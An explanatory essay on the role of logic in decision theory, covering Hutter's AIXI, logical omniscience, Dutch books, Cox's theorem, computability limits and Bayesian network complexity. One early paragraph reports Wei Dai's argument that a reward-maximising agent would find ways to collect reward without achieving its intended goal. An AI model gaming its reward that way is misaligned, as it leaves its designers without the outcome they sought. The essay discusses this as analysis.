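# Does rational decision-making need logic? Probability, proof and limited computation in ideal and bounded agents

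## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its actions will bring about. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard theory uses probabilities and assigns numerical values to outcomes. The role of logic, the study of which conclusions must be true if the premises are, is less settled. Some artificial intelligence researchers have held that a rational agent has to reason by deduction, while others have held that probability is enough and deduction is at most a convenient shortcut. A third possibility is that whether an agent needs logic depends on how much computing it can do.

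Marcus Hutter, then a researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, put that possibility into one sentence in April 2002 on the Everything list, a mailing list for discussing the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. On 17 April Wei Dai (2002), in *decision theory papers*, asked who else was interested in decision theory as it relates to that hypothesis, and posted the abstracts of two papers. One, by the physicist David Deutsch, was about probability in quantum theory. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, by the economist Barton Lipman, proposed a model of agents without logical omniscience, the idealisation that agents know every logical and mathematical consequence of what they know.

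Hutter answered a week later by pointing to his 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The paper describes an agent, now known as AIXI, that Hutter said makes optimal decisions in any environment, assuming only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, which the agent need not know. Hutter wrote that logic has a role in optimal decisions under limited resources, but "it plays no role in the unrestricted model".

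Hutter's claim has two parts. The first is that the best way for an agent with unlimited time and memory to decide involves no deduction. The second is that logic has a role once time and memory are limited. The second part is vaguer. Hutter may have meant that every optimal agent with limited resources must use logic, or only that logic is useful in building one. A single good design that relies on proofs would be enough to establish the weaker reading, but would leave the stronger one open.

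Dai's reply of 25 April, *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), discussed where the agent's goals are specified and did not address the claim about logic. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two computers that exchange messages. The agent sends decisions, the environment sends back information and rewards, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of the rewards. The environment's program therefore has to contain the agent's intended goal and judge whether the agent has achieved it. Dai argued that unless that judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to collect reward without accomplishing anything, much as drug abusers do. Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent and to allow goals about parts of the world that the agent never observes, since people care about what happens after they die. Dai thought this would be very difficult because it required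 a theory of the internal states of arbitrary programs, and hardly any such theory existed.

### Probability, proof and computation

To see what Hutter was claiming takes a handful of ideas from decision theory and the theory of computation.

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If a bet gains 10 units of utility with probability 0.3 and loses 2 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the bet if the alternative is worth 0. In *Optimal agents*, Nicholas Hay (2005) applies the same measure to whole agents. The utility function represents what we want, and an agent is optimal if no other agent has a higher expected utility.

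The probabilities have to come from somewhere. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any observations, and Bayes' rule tells it how to revise them. In a medical example from Peter Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, the prior probability that streptococcus is causing an infection is 0.01. The doctor then learns that the organism is gram-positive, is a coccus and grows in chains, and raises the probability to 0.7. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads

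odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not the hypothesis).

The odds rise from 1:99 to 7:3, so the doctor is treating those findings as 231 times as probable with streptococcus as without it.

Unlike induction, deduction gives a conclusion that is certain if its premises are true. Grace Solomonoff (2026) gives an example of each in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. A chatbot's claim that 2 plus 2 is 5 is certainly wrong, because 2 plus 2 is not 5. A robot that has sat still all 60 times she asked it to cook dinner will probably sit still the next time too, but that conclusion is inductive and could be wrong.

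A formal system consists of fixed axioms and inference rules, precise enough for a computer to check a proof line by line. For example, two axioms of arithmetic are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means "the number after y". In this notation, 1 + 1 is S(0) + S(0). The second axiom turns this into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2. These two steps are easy to check, but finding a proof can be much harder, because a program may have to search through a vast number of candidates, and there is in general no way to tell beforehand whether any of them will work.

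Something is computable if a program that always halts can calculate it exactly. The millionth digit of π is computable, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that the halting problem is not, because no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Hutter's unrestricted agent is not computable either, which Hutter calls its major drawback in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Probability*. No computer could run it exactly, however powerful. Even a computable agent can take too long to run. The bounded version in the same paper needs computing time of the order t·2^l, where t is a limit on time and l a limit on program length. At a length of 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already about 10^30.

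Needing a lot of computing time is also different from needing a lot of data. A chess player who knows all the rules needs no more data about them, but finding the best move from the opening position takes an enormous amount of computation. Cheeseman, by contrast, describes a black box that outputs a string of decimal digits. Before seeing any, an observer gives the next digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7. After 10,000 digits in which every numeral came up equally often and in no noticeable order, the observer still says 0.1, but the standard deviation around that figure has shrunk to about 0.003. The arithmetic is easy, but narrowing the estimate this much takes many observations. An agent with unlimited computation could find the best chess move, but it would still have to learn about its environment by observing it.

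### Logic against probability in early AI

With this claim, Hutter also took a side in a dispute that dates back to the beginnings of AI. At the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which many regard as the birth of the field, most participants worked on deductive projects. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reports that her husband Ray was the only one to concentrate wholly on induction by probability. John McCarthy feared that probabilistic methods would lead to unmanageable searches, while Ray Solomonoff thought that one badly chosen example could permanently disturb a machine that did not use probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, blames the slow progress that followed on an early commitment to deductive logic. In his account, Ray Solomonoff, and later Cheeseman, argued for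 probability but could not compete with Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson and others who wanted logic as the foundation. Hutter concedes that this is a caricature, and the two camps did exchange ideas. When Ray Solomonoff asked at Dartmouth how one might extrapolate a long sequence of symbols describing real events, McCarthy suggested imagining a computer that had printed the whole sequence so far and betting on the next symbol it would print. That remark helped Solomonoff develop the theory of induction on which AIXI is based, which ranks explanations by the length of the programs that produce them.

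In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) accepted that a reasoning program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every statement. They wrote that it was unclear how to do this for statements containing quantifiers ("all", "some") in a way that matches people's conviction, and that the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available. They also acknowledged a weakness in their own logical approach. To prove that dialling a number will get you into conversation with someone, a program must assume that the phone system works, that the directory has no misprint, that nobody has inked out the entry, and so on without end. McCarthy and Hayes suggested an operator meaning "normally" to handle this, but warned that the idea might prove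 useless.

Cheeseman argues that logicians have trouble with exceptions because they use logic for reasoning that is really uncertain. "All birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which is one piece of evidence among others about the bird in question. On this view, logic is an approximation to probability. When a belief is close enough to 0 or 1, one may treat it as settled and reason deductively, because that is usually easier. When the probabilities are unknown, Cheeseman would spread probability evenly over the possibilities and revise it as data come in. This is a reasonable approach to infections and dice, but it helps less with general statements in mathematics. Cheeseman suggests estimating a statement's probability by sampling possible worlds consistent with what one knows and counting those in which it holds, but a theorem of arithmetic holds in all of them,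 so this method would give it probability 1 even before anyone had found a proof.

Simon Parsons (2009) recalls in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* that the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence met in 1985 because its founders felt that the rest of the field was not giving their views on probability a fair hearing. Part of the resistance, according to Parsons, came from the mainstream opinion that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. The objection about computation, like McCarthy's in 1956, applies only to agents with bounded computing power, and those are the agents for which Hutter allows logic a role.

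The two camps have since moved closer. Grace Solomonoff considers them largely united, and David Poole, in *Logic, Knowledge Representation and Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats both as standards for good reasoning that emphasize different aspects of it. *The Role of Logic in AI*, a 2023 University of Rochester lecture, still presents logic as an essential tool for representing knowledge and reasoning soundly with it.

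### Three meanings of "needs logic"

Much of this disagreement is hard to settle because "logic" covers several things, and an agent may need one of them without the others.

One is coherence, which requires the agent's beliefs to respect the logical relations between statements. If A implies B, the agent may not think A more probable than B, and the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1. Cheeseman's medical example came from a textbook case in which an expert gave streptococcus a probability of 0.7 but was uneasy about giving 0.3 to its absence. The expert took the 0.3 as evidence against streptococcus, but Cheeseman points out that belief in its absence had just dropped from 0.99 to 0.3. Coherence is built into probability theory. Cheeseman cites R. T. Cox's result that the usual rules of probability follow if degrees of belief are real numbers, their extremes agree with logic, equivalent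 problems get equal answers, and a few similar conditions hold. These requirements constrain the agent's beliefs but not how the agent arrives at them.

Deduction as an activity is a stronger requirement, because the agent itself has to derive conclusions from premises, which takes time. The reasoning program that McCarthy and Hayes envisaged looks for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, and carries out the strategy if it finds one. They also describe a simpler program, the Missouri program, which does no searching. An experimenter supplies the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts once they establish that it should.

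An agent may also need a logical language in which to describe the world, and both of McCarthy and Hayes's programs have one. McCarthy and Hayes observe that a model of the world as a mass of particles, or as a network of interacting automata, might be true and still give no practical way to record that John is at home. An agent also needs to express incomplete knowledge. A robot may know that the key is in one of two drawers without knowing which, or that every door on a corridor is locked without having a list of the doors. Robert Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, argued that only systems based on formal logic and deduction had so far dealt with knowledge of this kind.

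Ordinary software can meet some of these requirements without the others. A weather program can hold a coherent table of probabilities without storing logical sentences or proving anything. A theorem prover makes deductions but may use no probabilities. A database can store facts as logical sentences and look them up without deducing anything from them.

Researchers also use logic to study agents from outside. *The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the research institute SRI, lists this use separately, as logic's role as an analytical tool. For example, a mathematician can use logic to prove that a thermostat keeps a room within two degrees of its target, even though the thermostat does no reasoning. Likewise, Hutter's use of logic to prove theorems about AIXI doesn't show that AIXI itself uses logic.

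The 2002 claim is best read as being about deduction and logical language. It can hardly be about coherence, since any agent that uses probabilities is already committed to keeping them coherent. Hutter's later account fits this reading. He wrote that deductive reasoning is not part of AIXI's architecture, because all knowledge of the world is tentative and deduction is an idealised limit for cases where probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. He thought AIXI might learn to reason logically where doing so earned it reward, but he had not shown this and said only that it would be interesting to do so.

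## An ideal Bayesian asked whether 8,633 is prime

Coherence alone involves a great deal of logic, as an ideal Bayesian shows. An ideal Bayesian gives a probability to every statement it can express, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and has unlimited time and memory. Suppose someone asks it whether 8,633 is prime.

### What the axioms contain

Three axioms are enough to define probabilities for sentences:

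1. The probability of a sentence A, written P(A), lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A is a logical truth, then P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that equivalent sentences have equal probability. If A and B are equivalent, exactly one of A and not-B must be true, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B).

Whether 8,633 is prime is a question of arithmetic rather than pure logic, but the axioms of arithmetic imply that 8,633 = 89 × 97. A coherent agent that is certain of those axioms must therefore assign probability 0 to 8,633 being prime. It must also be certain of every other logical consequence of what it is certain of, which makes it logically omniscient.

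Real agents are very different from ideal Bayesians. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes on decision theory, someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. You could win by saying "181 and 457", and an ideal Bayesian who wanted the money would do so. Schwarz also discusses chess, in which either one player can force a win or both can force a draw, as Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913. Two ideal Bayesians would know which, so before the first move they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign.

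### Is a sure loss irrational?

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is about betting. It treats an agent's probability for a statement as the price the agent will pay for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. As the computer scientist Ernest Davis explains in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent whose bets violate the axioms is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

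Suppose an agent is 70% sure that 8,633 is prime and pays 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it is. Because 8,633 is composite in every possible world, the agent has accepted a sure loss of 0.70.

The two losses differ in what the bookmaker needs to know. A bookmaker can exploit the agent with the odd views on rain just by looking at its prices, but to exploit the other agent deliberately, the bookmaker has to know that 8,633 is composite, which the agent doesn't know. If neither of them has worked this out, the sale looks to both like an ordinary gamble. A bookmaker who has worked it out has an advantage like that of someone who has already seen tomorrow's weather.

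A defender of the argument can answer that the factors of 8,633 follow from what the agent already believes, unlike tomorrow's weather. The agent could find them by dividing 8,633 by each of the 24 primes up to its square root (about 92.9), the last of which is 89. An agent that stopped after 23 divisions would have good reason to be more confident that the number is prime than when it started. Among the numbers up to 8,633 with no prime factor below 89, more than a thousand are prime and only two, 7,921 and 8,633, are composite. Such an agent might sensibly pay 0.99 for the ticket, which is more than it would have paid before dividing, so its sure loss would be larger.

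Whether it should have done the last division depends on what a division costs. If each one cost 0.05, all 24 would cost 1.20, more than the ticket could pay. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised this difficulty in a passage that opens Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The sure-loss argument still holds for an agent with free and unlimited computation, which has no excuse for not dividing. For any other agent, it shows that the agent lacks a piece of information, and the agent may have been right not to do the divisions needed to get it.

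### Does probability extend logic?

Richard Cox's theorem, which Cheeseman relied on, supports the axioms without appealing to bets. The physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded from it that probability theory is "extended logic" and that its rules are "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. If that were right, an ideal Bayesian would need no separate faculty of logic.

Even if one accepts Cox's premises, the axioms settle much less than this suggests. Davis imagines an experimenter who tells people that there are about 400,000 Roman Catholic priests and shows them photographs of priests, all men. Suppose one subject starts with a probability of 0.1 that all priests are men, 0.1 that none are, and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs, the probability that all are men has risen to 0.6. Another subject treats the sex of each priest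 as a separate coin toss, and after 11 photographs still gives the generalisation a probability of 2^−399,989. Both subjects are coherent. The coin-toss prior is absurd for priests but about right for the sex of babies born in Brazil last year. Cox's theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two priors.

In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on the website Meaningness, David Chapman objects that probability theory extends only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic treats each statement as a single unit. If *a* stands for "all men are mortal", *b* for "Socrates is a man" and *c* for "Socrates is mortal", propositional logic can't derive *c* from *a* and *b*. That requires predicate logic, which represents objects, their relations, and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Cox's theorem concerns only propositional logic. Its original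 proof was also wrong. Others have since repaired it, but the theorem requires negation to be a twice-differentiable function, a condition not everyone finds intuitive.

Chapman describes a biologist who believes that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests then indicate a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, and the same probability that Harold is. The probability that Arthur and Harold are the same animal is 0.01. These results should lower the biologist's confidence in the general statement, but Chapman holds that probability theory can't determine by how much, because it doesn't cover reasoning from particular cases to quantified statements.

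The logician Haim Gaifman outlined an answer in 1964, long before Chapman wrote, by showing how to define probabilities for the sentences of a predicate language. His method spreads probability over models, each a complete description of which objects exist and how they are related. The probability of a sentence is then the total probability of the models in which it is true. In the case of Edward, each of the three findings (that Arthur is a father, that Harold is, and that they are different animals) fails with probability 0.01, so all three hold with probability at least 0.97. If Edward is certainly a vertebrate, "every vertebrate has exactly one father" has a probability of at most 0.03.

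This answers the objection that probability cannot handle quantified statements, but only by using predicate logic to specify the models and which sentences are true in them. So Chapman is right that probability theory does not contain predicate logic or make it unnecessary. Chapman also asks about assigning probabilities to statements that already have a probability inside a quantifier, such as "for anything that is a raven, the probability that it is black is 0.99". This requires a language that can refer to probabilities, and Chapman reports that logicians have worked out only restricted versions.

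### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Predicate logic also makes the problem of omniscience much worse. In propositional logic, an agent with enough time can check every combination of true and false, but no amount of time is enough for an agent with opinions about all of arithmetic.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of induction to meet two conditions. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should include at least arithmetic. Its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that these conditions conflict.

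Under a rule that goes back to Gaifman's 1964 paper, the probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. This is natural if every object has a name, because "some number is F" then means "0 is F, or 1 is F, or 2 is F", and so on. A coherent agent must give probability 0 or 1 to any arithmetical statement that a finite calculation can settle, such as "8,633 is prime". By Gaifman's rule, the probability that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes is a limit of zeros and ones, so it must also be 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies as more quantifiers are added, so the agent gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, whether or not anyone can prove them. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of its truths, so no formula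 can define the agent's probabilities either, and therefore no program can compute them.

Gaifman and Marc Snir knew this in 1982. They treated arithmetic as a fixed background and asked only whether the probabilities of simple empirical statements were definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that was the purpose of the project. They try weakening the axioms instead, dropping Gaifman's rule and requiring only that the agent give probability 1 to whatever is provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and that probabilities add up when two sentences are provably incompatible.

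No program can calculate such probabilities to any desired accuracy. Suppose one could. We could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always choosing so that everything accepted so far has positive joint probability. At least one of the two always keeps that probability positive, and the program could find one by calculating accurately enough. It would never accept the negation of a theorem, because that has probability 0. The result would be a computable, consistent list that contains every theorem and includes every sentence or its negation, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

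A program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit. One method is to accept each sentence in turn unless its negation follows from the sentences already accepted. The program cannot be sure that the negation doesn't follow, but it can accept the sentence for now, keep searching for a proof of the negation, and revise its answer if it finds one. It will revise its answer on any given sentence only finitely many times, but it cannot tell when it has made the last revision. This method assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues obtain intermediate probabilities, which can respond to evidence, by averaging several such functions that start from different assumptions about the empirical world. But they regard the result as useless for finite beings, because there is no bound on how far the current answer is from the final one. Logical induction, an algorithm published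 in 2016, instead gives up coherence at every finite stage.

Coherence is a condition on beliefs, not on the process that produces them, so for particular kinds of arithmetical question an agent can use a trick instead of the full calculation. Schwarz makes a similar point about expected utility. A fielder can catch a ball without computing its trajectory by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range. No trick can cover all of arithmetic, because the trick would itself be a program, and an ideal Bayesian with opinions about every arithmetical sentence would have to do something that no computer can, however fast it is and however long it runs.

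### Relaxing omniscience

In 1967 Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by dropping its assumption of omniscience. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Hacking, in the same year, was more hopeful. He suggested replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A logical truth then has to get probability 1 only once the person knows that it is a logical truth. Someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, may still doubt B if they haven't yet put the two together. On this view the agent that paid 0.70 for the ticket did nothing wrong, because as far as it knew, the ticket could pay. But coherence becomes a much weaker standard, since an agent that has never proved anything may hold almost any combination of probabilities. The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience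 in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objected that proposals of this sort keep too little of the mathematics of probability and bring in the troublesome notion of knowledge.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that probabilities can change through thinking alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and applied the idea to computer chess, where a program's estimate of its chances changes as it looks further ahead, although it learns no new facts about the position. An agent with such probabilities works towards coherence and may be incoherent on the way. Garber points out that this goal gives the agent very little guidance. Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and gives 0.3 to the hypothesis and a certain observation both being true. It then discovers that the hypothesis implies the observation, so coherence requires the two probabilities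 to be equal. It can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5, or move both to 0.8. Coherence allows all of these, so it does not determine whether the discovery counts for the hypothesis or against it.

Garber was responding to a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. In Garber's view, Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory implied the anomaly. An ideal Bayesian could never make such a discovery, because it would have known about the implication as soon as it considered the theory. The assumption of logical omniscience therefore causes trouble for the Bayesian account of empirical science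 as well as mathematics.

To allow for discoveries of this kind, Garber adds sentences of the form "A implies B" to the language as indivisible units. The agent can be uncertain about them, as it can about rain. To make them behave somewhat like implications, Garber requires that an agent who becomes certain of both A and "A implies B" also become certain of B. Garber then proves that a coherent agent can meet this condition and still give every such sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

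In the Mercury case, suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2, the claim that it implies the anomaly 0.3, and both together 0.12. When the derivation succeeds, the probability of the theory rises to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. If the physicist had given 0.03 to both together, the same derivation would have lowered it to 0.1, and that would have been equally coherent. Garber's construction lets an agent learn from a proof, but the prior determines what the agent learns. It also doesn't explain how the agent finds proofs, because the calculation doesn't use the content of "A implies B". Garber accepts this. He thinks of Bayesian methods as a hand-held calculator for particular problems, and rejects the idea of a single robot that reasons about all of science.

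Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), whose abstract Dai posted to the Everything list, starts from the agent's choices instead. An agent can have either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. The digit is not 1, so the box contains $200. An omniscient agent would take the box and would not sell it for less than $200. Someone who has no idea what the digit is might assign a probability of 0.1 to its being 1, value the box at about $180, and gladly sell it for $190. To represent this person as maximising expected utility, we have to include a logically impossible state of the world in which the digit is 1.

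Lipman considers only the agent's preferences given consistent information, and works out from them which impossible states the agent must be treating as possible. If the agent reacts differently to two logically equivalent pieces of information, the model needs an impossible state in which one is true and the other is not. Lipman sees several problems with adding all the impossible states from the start. One is that Savage's method derives probabilities from what the agent would prefer after learning various things. With all the impossible states included, these preferences would have to cover a choice among three envelopes after learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. It is hard to see what a sensible preference would be.

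Lipman's model keeps the expected-utility framework and places only weak conditions on the agent's preferences. But its impossible states describe what the agent does. A designer can't use them to work out how to build an agent, and the agent can't use them to decide what to think about next. The model also allows many failures of omniscience but not those of an agent with a fixed budget for computation, which matter a great deal for Hutter's claim. Suppose an agent can make ten steps of deduction before it has to act. It can just get from A to B, or from B to C, but it runs out of time going from A to C. For this agent, A is at least as informative as B, and B is at least as informative as C, but A is not as informative as C. Lipman acknowledges that the model excludes such agents, because its relation "more informative than" has to be transitive.

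### The cost of inference

Garber's agent may doubt that one statement implies another, but it must still recognise every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not". Even this modest amount of logic can require more computation than a bounded agent can do.

The first difficulty is storage. Schwarz considers a robot with beliefs about just 50 independent propositions. There are 2^50 combinations of true and false, more than 10^15, and in general the robot needs a probability for each. A Bayesian network reduces this number because most things depend directly on only a few others. For each proposition, the network stores how probable it is given its parents, the few propositions it directly depends on. Suppose that warm weather makes it more likely both that a window is open and that people are on the street, but that once you know whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't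 change the probability that people are on the street. The network then needs five numbers instead of seven, and the savings become much larger with more propositions.

But a compact network does not guarantee quick answers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including thousands of scheduling and design problems that most researchers believe have none. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

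The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For the formula "(X or Y) and (not-X or not-Y)", it treats X and Y as independent coin tosses, each true with probability 1/2. It then adds a node for each bracket, which is true exactly when the bracket is, and a final node F, which is true when both brackets are. Only X and Y are random, and their values determine the other nodes by the rules of logic.

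| X | Y | X or Y | not-X or not-Y | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

Each row has probability 1/4, so P(F) = 1/2. Adding the brackets "(X or not-Y)" and "(not-X or Y)" rules out the two remaining rows, and P(F) falls to 0. In general, P(F) is above 0 exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem whose solutions are easy to check. For a formula of moderate length with 100 variables, the network has a few hundred nodes, but the table would have about 10^30 rows.

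Approximating P(F) is easy when the agent has no evidence to take into account. If it tosses the coins 10,000 times, the fraction of times F comes out true will usually be within 0.01 of P(F). Approximation becomes hard when the agent has to condition on something it has observed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate such a conditional probability with a guaranteed error of anything less than 1/2. A guess of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so guaranteeing any improvement on that guess is hard in the worst case.

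A small addition to the network shows why. Let W be a rare event, independent of the coins, with probability 1/16. Suppose the agent learns that F or W is true and asks how probable F is. For the original formula, the answer is (1/2)/(17/32) = 16/17, or about 0.94. For the formula with all four brackets, it is 0, because only W can have happened. With n variables, setting the probability of W to 1/2^(2n) makes the answer close to 1 if the formula has any solution and exactly 0 if it has none. Any estimate with an error safely below 1/2 would distinguish the two cases and so solve the satisfiability problem. Tossing the coins doesn't help, because if only one of the 2^100 assignments works, the agent will almost never see a toss that fits the evidence.

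Both theorems are about the worst case. Inference is fast in networks where at most one path connects any two nodes and each node has few parents, and many practical networks are close enough to this. A bounded agent can keep to such networks, or use approximations that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. Schwarz notes that some artificial systems also decide how precisely to calculate, and put in more effort when more is at stake.

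## AIXI: an optimal agent with unlimited computation

The axioms of probability let an ideal Bayesian start from almost any prior. Hutter's AIXI uses a particular prior, which covers every computable environment, and adds a rule for choosing actions.

### The formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb, and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Its life ends after cycle m. Hutter writes its choice of action in one line:

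aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The round brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

Each q is a program for U, a universal computer, which can run any program. The program takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined giving the computer a series of fair coin tosses as its program. The probability of tossing a particular ten-bit program is then 1/1,024. Solomonoff's prior for a string of symbols is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with that string.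 Noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. Once a program's output differs from the agent's history, the sum permanently excludes it. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

The rest of the formula describes planning. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action in response. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.

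Suppose that only three programs still fit the history, with lengths of 3, 5 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. Dividing each weight by the total, 11/64, gives probabilities of 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is the true environment and 0 otherwise. Action B gives a reward of 3 if either of the other two programs is the true environment and 0 otherwise. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 8/11 for A and 3 × 3/11 = 9/11 for B, so AIXI chooses B, although B will probably give no reward. AIXI reaches this decision by running programs, comparing strings, multiplying and adding, without applying any rule of inference.

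With two cycles left, the alternation matters. The best plan fixed in advance is to take B twice, which has an expected total reward of 18/11. But the agent can tell from the first reward whether the first program is the true one, and then switch if needed. If it starts with B, it has a 3/11 chance of earning 3 twice and an 8/11 chance of earning 0 and then 1 from A, so its expected total is 26/11. If it starts with A, the expected total is 25/11. The formula therefore includes the value of information without a separate term for it.

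Solomonoff's prior also learns quickly when it only has to predict. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) derives a bound on its errors for any computable sequence. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the prior gave the symbol that came next. Over the whole infinite sequence, the squares of these errors sum to at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. For a 100-bit program the limit is about 35, so the prior can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less at most 138 times.

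### What Hutter says about logic

In the same text, Hutter calls probability theory and utility theory the heart of the model and says that logical reasoning about the external world plays "at best, an emergent role". He means that if we could inspect the short programs AIXI relies on in realistic environments, we might find familiar AI methods in them, although he calls this pure speculation.

Suppose an examiner shows AIXI formulas of propositional logic, asks whether each is true under every assignment of true and false, and gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A program that stores the examiner's past answers in a list has to grow with every question, but a program that checks truth tables does not. After enough questions, the truth-table programs will have most of the weight. AIXI then runs them to find the rewards for "yes" and "no", and gives the answer with the higher reward.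 Its leading hypotheses now contain a procedure for doing logic, but its rule for choosing actions has not changed.

AIXI can discard a program without representing an argument for doing so. One might object that discarding a program is itself a deduction. If the program were the environment, the reward would have been 1, but the reward was 0, so the program is not the environment. That argument is valid, but AIXI only needs to compare the predicted reward with the actual one, much as a combination lock compares the number entered with the correct one.

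AIXI also does not need a logical language. It can represent the fact that a key is in one of two drawers, without specifying which, if some of the programs that still have weight put it in one drawer and the rest put it in the other. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat induction as a counterpart to deduction, not as a system that contains it. Their table pairs each part of a deductive system with an inductive counterpart. Bayes' rule corresponds to modus ponens (from A and "A implies B", infer B), the prior to the axioms, and universal induction to a universal theorem prover.

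### Decrypting a message without mathematics

Hutter uses decryption to show what AIXI does where a person would use mathematics. In RSA encryption, the public key includes a number n that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message using n, but the only known practical way to decrypt it uses the primes.

A key with n = 8,633 is far too small to be secure, but it shows the method. A number is encrypted by raising it to the fifth power, dividing by 8,633 and keeping the remainder, so the message 10 becomes 5,037. Someone who knows that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can work out that the power needed for decryption is 5,069. Raising 5,037 to that power, dividing by 8,633 and keeping the remainder gives back 10.

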